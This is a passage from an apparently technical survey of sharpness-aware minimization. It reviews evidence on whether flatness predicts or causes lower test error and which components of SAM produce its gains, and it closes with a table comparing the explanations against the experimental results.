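| Several architectures and optimisers pooled | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |

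Sharpness measured over a wide neighbourhood of the weights usually predicts test error much better than sharpness measured locally. The size of the perturbation also matters much more than the choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue as a summary of curvature. This weakens the case for the Hessian measurements usually cited for SAM, because they describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the weights.

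When networks from different sources are pooled, weight length predicts poorly, while the function norm keeps the contradiction rate low with either kind of sharpness. Most of the predictive power in those rows therefore seems to come from the function norm, which isn't a measure of flatness. This may be partly because Cheng and colleagues define the gap by the loss. A wrong prediction adds more cross-entropy loss when the outputs are large, so a network with smaller outputs can have a smaller gap in loss without making fewer errors.

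The wide residual network without batch normalisation remains unexplained. None of the 16 combinations predicted its gap well.

### Testing whether flatness is the cause

To show that flatness lowers test error, an experiment must change flatness without changing anything else that affects test error. This is hard because any training method that lowers sharpness also changes the network in other ways. In one attempt, Han and colleagues (2025) added a flatness measure directly to the training loss to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data.

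Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a flaw in the measure they used. It looks only at the last layer, with weight matrix W, inputs h and predicted probabilities p:

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²).

This is an upper bound on a more exact measure of relative flatness, which already accounts for rescaling. But W has one row per class, and adding the same vector to every row changes all the class scores by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. With two classes and one input feature, for example, the rows (−1) and (1) give ‖W‖² = 2. Adding 1 to each row gives (0) and (2), with ‖W‖² = 4, and adding 10 instead gives (9) and (11), with ‖W‖² = 202. The network makes the same predictions in all three cases, but its measured sharpness differs by a factor of up to 101.

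The second case is a standard way to write a classifier, with a row of zeros for one reference class. Opazo proved that this convention doubles the measure on average, compared with rows centred on zero. It also changes the measure's gradient, so a penalty based on the measure can push two networks with identical predictions towards different ones. In 45 paired one-step tests on arithmetic-style and image tasks, the predictions of such networks diverged under the original penalty when Opazo shifted the rows strongly, but not when he centred the rows first.

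In long CIFAR-10 runs, the penalty substantially reduced performance on new data, and the network recovered when the penalty was removed. The evidence that it delays generalisation specifically after memorisation was less consistent. Such effects show that the penalty matters, but not that flatness does, because two networks that compute the same function can get different penalties.

SAM is itself an experiment of this kind, with mixed results. Wen and colleagues' network with bias terms became flatter but did worse on new data. Their network with layer normalisation did well, but not because training favoured flatter solutions. In Deng and Pang's 900 networks, the settings that forced the weights into flatter minima tended to give lower accuracy, although some of those settings were too extreme for the networks to train well.

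The correlation between flatness and lower test error is most reliable when very little else changes, as when SAM and ordinary training use the same batch size, or when ResNets are trained with the same augmentation. Even then it can fail, as it did for the vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Sharpness alone does not predict which of two differently trained networks will have the lower test error. Adding a complexity measure improves the prediction, but when the networks come from different sources, the improvement comes mostly from the function norm. The claim that flatness causes lower test error has support from proofs and experiments only for particular networks and data, and it is false in some equally simple cases. SAM reliably lowers curvature, but this has not yet been shown to explain its lower test error.

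## Which parts of SAM produce the gain

SAM perturbs the weights before computing the gradient. It moves them uphill rather than at random, uses the same batch for both steps, and perturbs every layer throughout training. Researchers have varied these choices one at a time. The results help to separate the explanations for SAM's gain, because each explanation implies that some choices should matter more than others.

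### Uphill against random perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 in four ways: with no perturbation, with a random perturbation before each gradient, with n-SAM and with 128-SAM. They used batches of 128 and standard augmentation in all runs, and the best of six radii between 0.025 and 0.4 for each SAM version. Only 128-SAM lowered the test error substantially, while random perturbations helped marginally. Foret and colleagues also found that random perturbations of a fixed length gave lower accuracy than uphill ones for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10.

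In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (November 2026), Han, Kleesiek and Kamp ran a stricter control. They replaced SAM's ascent step with a step of the same length in a random direction and kept everything else the same. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and averaged the results over epochs 201 to 250 and three runs. They also tried replacing the ascent step with much larger random noise added to the weights.

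| Method | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.0002 | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| SAM with a random direction | 0.0002 | 99.0% | 76.5% |
| SGD | 0.0002 | 99.0% | 76.7% |
| SGD | 0 | 100.0% | 78.1% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.0625 per weight | 0 | 98.5% | 79.5% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.075 per weight | 0 | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.0875 per weight | 0 | 89.8% | 79.6% |

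SAM does no better than SGD when it moves the weights in a random direction. This is not very surprising, because a random step of SAM's length barely affects the network. On average it raises the loss by ρ²/(2p) times the trace of the Hessian, where p is the number of weights. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, ρ = 0.05 and a trace of 1,000, the increase is about 0.0000001.

Random noise needs to be far larger to have an effect. With a standard deviation of 0.075 per weight, the noise vector has a length of about 250, which is 5,000 times SAM's default radius. Noise of that size came within half a point of SAM's validation accuracy, but the network then misclassified 4% of its training images, whereas SAM fitted almost all of them. The two methods seem to regularise in different ways. (The noise runs also used no weight decay, so the comparison with SAM isn't exact.)

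*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) reports results consistent with this. It compares SAM with tuned random perturbations on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding noise to the trained weights before testing. SAM did better than random perturbations when this noise was small but worse when it was large.

Han and colleagues also tested whether SAM's perturbations could be recorded and reused. They took the mean and standard deviation of each weight's perturbation over every ten batches of a SAM run, then drew new perturbations from those statistics during a separate SGD run. Validation accuracy was 78.4% to 78.6%, barely above the 78.1% of SGD. Knowing how much SAM typically moves each weight is therefore not enough to reproduce its gain, and the perturbation seems to need a closer link to the current weights and batch.

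### Why both steps should use the same batch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's n-SAM computed its ascent step from a second random batch, because using all 50,000 training images would have been far too slow. Its ascent steps were therefore as noisy as those in their 128-SAM runs. The difference was that 128-SAM used the same examples for the perturbation and the descent gradient, and n-SAM did not.

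A short calculation shows why this matters. Without normalisation, the gradient of batch B after an ascent step computed from batch A is approximately

∇L_B + ρ H_B ∇L_A.

If A and B are the same batch, the second term is the gradient of (ρ/2)‖∇L_B‖². Averaged over batches of m examples, ‖∇L_B‖² equals ‖∇L‖² + V/m, where V is the variance of the single-example gradients, summed over all the weights. If A and B are independent, the second term averages to ρH∇L, and V drops out. The two versions therefore minimise, on average,

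same batch: L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + (ρ/2m) V
different batches: L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖².

Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, derived the same two penalties for m-SAM and for n-SAM with a full-batch ascent step. They proved that a continuous random process with these penalties follows the algorithm closely when η and ρ are small. With normalisation, the penalty has no simple formula, but it still tends to grow as m shrinks.

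Gradients of different examples still count towards V when they cancel in the average, much as in the diagonal networks. Late in training the average gradient is small, so the V term dominates. For the cross-entropy loss, V is then roughly the trace of the Hessian, which links this result to Wen and colleagues' finding that SAM with single examples reduces the trace.

*VASSO* (2025) disputes that variance explains the benefit of small groups. It describes a version of SAM that computes the ascent step on a different batch of the same size. The ascent gradient has the same variance, but accuracy is lower. The calculation above predicts this result, because the variance only becomes a penalty when both steps share a batch. The paper's second objection is harder to answer. It reports a case in which performance fell as m got smaller, even with a carefully tuned ρ, so the preference for small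 groups may not be universal.

In most published tests, SAM gains more when m, the number of examples used to compute each perturbation, is smaller. With batches of 256, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that test error fell steadily as they reduced m. When they raised both the batch size and m to 1,024, SAM's gain shrank to about 0.2 points.

They also tested two other reasons why small groups might help. The first was that batch normalisation, which rescales activations using batch statistics, regularises more strongly when the groups are small. However, 4-SAM still clearly beat 256-SAM when they replaced it with group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch. The second was that a single ascent step finds the maximum more accurately for a small group.

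### Finding the maximum more accurately

If SAM works by minimising the worst-case loss, a better search for the worst case should improve SAM. Foret and colleagues trained a wide residual network with one to five ascent steps, running each setting 20 times.

| Ascent steps | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77% | 16.72% |
| 2 | 2.76% | 16.59% |
| 3 | 2.73% | 16.62% |
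| 5 | 2.77% | 16.60% |

On CIFAR-10, five steps did no better than one. On CIFAR-100, several steps were better by about 0.1 points, a statistically significant difference. The extra steps did find weights with higher training error near the end of training. On CIFAR-10, the estimated rise was 0.17 percentage points with one step and 2.26 with five.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried ten ascent steps instead of one, with groups of 256 and 4 examples. On CIFAR-10, the best radius fell from 0.1 to 0.05, and the test error did not noticeably improve. A more accurate search finds a higher loss within the same distance, so a radius that suits one step can be too large for ten.

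This may also explain why test error rose when Foret and colleagues restored the Hessian term that SAM drops from its gradient. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that restoring the term made the radius ρ effectively too large. If they are right, a smaller ρ might remove the increase in error. Foret and colleagues called the experiment initial and asked for further work.

### Normalising the ascent step

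Removing SAM's normalisation, the division by the gradient's length, reduces accuracy little if ρ is retuned. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's long runs on CIFAR-10, SAM's gain fell from 0.8 to 0.6 points without it. On CIFAR-100, the test error was 19.22% with normalisation and 19.30% without it, well within the variation between runs. The best ρ was 0.2 with normalisation and 0.3 without it, so removing the normalisation but keeping the old ρ could give a worse result. With 60% of the labels wrong, the best test errors of the two versions were also almost identical.

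Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023), in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, nevertheless argue that normalisation matters because it stabilises the algorithm and lets SAM keep drifting along a connected set of minima. They add that both properties make SAM less sensitive to its settings. That claim fits the retuning experiment, where normalisation added little once ρ was tuned. The drift is harder to reconcile with that experiment. If drift produced most of SAM's gain and depended on normalisation, removing normalisation should have cost more than a quarter of the gain. Unnormalised SAM may still drift in practice, because the gradient of a small batch stays above zero long after the average gradient has become tiny.

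### When in training SAM matters

SAM has its effect late in training. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion switched between standard training and SAM partway through, early SAM alone added nothing, while a short late phase gave a clear gain. The late phases used radii of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100, larger than the usual best value of 0.1. The gain changed gradually with the time of the switch. On CIFAR-10, the weights before and after the late SAM phase lay in the same valley, with no loss barrier on the straight line between them. SAM therefore seems to move the network to a better part of the valley it is already in.

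Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, showed that using SAM only at the end of training can work almost as well as using it throughout. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained with SGD and switched to SAM for the last one to five of 200 epochs nearly matched the test error of full SAM, at the usual radius of 0.05. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian also fell to about the same level as with full SAM. Five epochs of SAM add 2.5% to the computation, compared with 100% for full SAM.

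Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with other convolutional networks, small vision transformers, adaptive SAM and unnormalised SAM, and found the same pattern. When they instead used SAM for the first 80% of training and then switched to SGD, test error and sharpness were both substantially higher than with SAM throughout.

One result from Andriushchenko and Flammarion seems to conflict with this, since they found that switching from SAM to ordinary training for the last tenth of a run did no harm. The learning rate may account for the difference. They divided it by ten at 50% and again at 75% of the run, so after a switch at 90% the weights could hardly move. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out the last cut in the learning rate, so SGD could undo more of what SAM had done. In a small full-batch experiment, they found that the top eigenvalue rose rapidly as soon as training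 switched back from SAM to gradient descent.

In their theory, late SAM first leaves the minimum that SGD found, then settles at a flatter one in the same valley. Their toy example uses the loss ½ tanh²(v · tanh(u)), which is zero wherever v = 0 and has curvature tanh²(u) there. SGD stops at a point with a large u. SAM moves off the line v = 0 and returns to it at a smaller u, where the curvature is lower.

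The first phase rests on a stability condition. Let F be the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, B the batch size, and γ a measure of how closely the gradient noise follows the curvature. A minimum can hold the weights only if

SGD: F² ≤ B/(η²γ)
SAM: F² (1 + ρ²γF²/B) ≤ B/(η²γ).

SAM's condition is stricter than SGD's. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that SGD ends close to its limit, in which case SAM would have to leave the minimum SGD found. Solving the two conditions shows that the ratio between the limits on F depends only on ρ/η. With ρ = 0.1, the radius Zhou and colleagues used for unnormalised SAM, SAM's limit is 21% below SGD's at a learning rate of 0.1 and 80% below it at 0.004, the rate at the end of the CIFAR-10 run. This may partly explain why SAM has more effect late in training, assuming SGD has time to sharpen up to its new, looser limit after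 each cut in the learning rate.

The theory of the second phase fits less well. Zhou and colleagues proved that SAM's loss falls exponentially, but only for ρ of at most η/24. At that radius, SAM's limit on F is less than 0.1% below SGD's, so the theorem covers only runs in which SAM's solution would be negligibly flatter than SGD's. Their proof that SAM stays in the same valley covers only a single weight and full-batch gradients. They acknowledge that the theory assumes a squared loss and a constant multiplier, and does not explain why early SAM has so little effect.

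The radius experiments also suggest that the late phase matters. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion lowered ρ on the same schedule as the learning rate, test error increased. Behdin and Mazumder had found a very small benefit from reducing ρ over time, so the result may depend on the schedule.

### Perturbing only the normalisation layers

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard mean and variance, then multiply them by a trainable scale and add a trainable shift. In a wide residual network, these scales and shifts make up about 0.05% of the weights (18,000 of 36.5 million). *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (Müller, Rolnick and colleagues, 2023) restricted SAM's ascent step to the scales and shifts, while the descent step still updated every weight. The table gives results on CIFAR-100, with three runs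 per method. Sharpness is the worst-case adaptive measure, with normalised outputs and ρ = 0.005.

| Weights that the ascent step perturbs | Test accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| None (SGD) | 80.71% | 0.201 |
| All | 83.11% | 0.139 |
| Only the normalisation layers | 84.19% | 0.296 |
| A random 0.05% | 80.97% | – |
| 0.05% chosen by Fisher information | 83.14% | – |
| 50% chosen by Fisher information | 83.94% | – |

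Of the three networks that Müller and colleagues measured, the one trained by perturbing only the normalisation layers was both the most accurate and the sharpest. Its error rate was 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the SGD network, yet it was almost 50% sharper. Perturbing a random set of weights of the same size gained almost nothing, so the benefit does not come simply from perturbing fewer weights. The rank of the features fell by about the same amount whether SAM perturbed all the weights or only the normalisation layers. In this experiment, therefore, the gain in accuracy came with lower feature rank but not always with lower sharpness.

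The gains also appeared in transformers. A tiny vision transformer on CIFAR-100 reached 63.79% with AdamW, 64.70% with full SAM and 69.84% with the restricted version. On ImageNet the restricted version was competitive but not always the best. With strong augmentation on CIFAR-100, full SAM was slightly better for the small ResNet-56.

However, when Müller and colleagues perturbed everything except the normalisation layers, standard SAM kept roughly its usual accuracy, while the usual form of adaptive SAM lost much of its accuracy. They suggest that adaptive SAM's perturbation already falls mostly on the normalisation layers.

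### Gains and the number of weights

If a network is too small to fit its training data in many ways, SAM has few solutions to choose between. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization*, tested whether SAM's gain grows with the number of weights. They trained up to ten sizes of network on each of eight tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis, predicting properties of molecules and playing an Atari game. SAM did little for the smallest networks, and its gain tended to grow with size on every task.

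The best radius, ρ, also tended to grow with network size. A network with four times as many weights needs twice the radius to change each weight by the same typical amount. Shin and colleagues suggest that larger networks benefit from having a greater number of flat solutions and from tolerating a larger ρ, which strengthens SAM's bias towards those solutions. In a one-dimensional regression problem, SAM and SGD found similar curves with 5 or 10 hidden units, but SAM's curves were much simpler than SGD's with 100 or 1,000.

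The effect was larger when some training labels were wrong. At the highest noise level, SAM's gain in accuracy rose from 5 points for small networks to nearly 50 for large ones. But the gain no longer grew with size when either weight decay or early stopping was removed, or in vision transformers without pretraining. SAM was more than 10 points worse than SGD on linearised networks, whose output depends linearly on the weights. This makes it unlikely that large networks benefit from SAM simply because they behave more like linear models.

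Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a different pattern when they varied the width of a residual network. SAM helped small networks little or not at all. Its gain was largest at a width factor of 16 and smaller at 64. The experiments consistently show little gain for very small networks, but their results differ on whether the gain keeps growing as networks get larger. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise theory for the trend.

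### The explanations against the results

The table compares nine of these results with the explanations. "Predicted" means that the result follows from the explanation's theorem or mechanism, even if only in a simplified model. "Contradicted" means that the explanation implies the opposite, and "not addressed" means that it implies neither.

Several marks were judgement calls. The flatness bound depends only on the final weights, and measured sharpness and test error moved together, so the timing results count in its favour. However, it does not explain how a few epochs of SAM can flatten a network. The bound fails on group size, because taking a separate worst case for each group can only raise it. It would therefore rank 128-SAM last of the perturbation methods, although 128-SAM was the only one that helped substantially.

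Theories of SAM's implicit bias do not always agree. The drift described by Dai and colleagues requires normalisation, but the diagonal-network analysis does not. The diagonal-network analysis also wrongly predicts that the benefit of early SAM is permanent, because SAM shrinks the product w₊w₋ and ordinary training then leaves it unchanged. The prediction about network size is only qualitative.

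In the signal-and-noise model, the ascent step switches off the filters that respond to the noise in the current images. An ascent step from a different batch would leave those filters on, because the noise in other images points in almost perpendicular directions. A short random step would also leave them on.

| Result | Flatness bound | Implicit bias | Features and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps of SAM's length do not help | Contradicted: the proof supports random noise at least as strongly | Predicted: random steps leave SGD's escape condition unchanged | Predicted: a short random step barely changes the response to noise |
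| Small groups help and n-SAM does not | Contradicted: the bound is higher for smaller groups | Predicted: gradients of different examples cancel less in small groups | Predicted: the ascent step must use the same images as the descent step |
| Extra ascent steps help little or not at all | Contradicted: a more accurate maximum should help | Not addressed: the theorems for batches assume one step | Not addressed: the analyses assume one step |
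| Restoring the Hessian term raises test error | Contradicted: the exact gradient should minimise the objective better | Not addressed: the term changes which curvature falls, but no theorem compares test errors | Not addressed: the analyses leave the term out |
| Removing normalisation costs little after retuning | Not addressed: the bound does not involve the update | Predicted: the bias in diagonal networks arises without normalisation | Not addressed: the theory does not compare the two versions |
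| SAM in the last epochs is nearly enough | Predicted: the final weights are about as flat as with full SAM | Predicted: SAM leaves sharp minima and drifts to flatter ones | Not addressed: the theorem covers SAM followed by SGD, not the reverse |
| Early SAM alone adds little | Predicted: the final weights are sharper than with full SAM | Contradicted: in diagonal networks the early bias is permanent | Contradicted: in the theorem the gain survives a switch to SGD |
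| Perturbing only normalisation layers can beat full SAM | Contradicted: these networks are sharper | Not addressed: the models have no normalisation layers | Not addressed: the models have no normalisation layers |
| The gain tends to grow with network size | Not addressed: the bound does not compare SAM with SGD | Predicted: larger networks have more perfect fits to choose from | Not addressed: no theorem relates the gain to network size |
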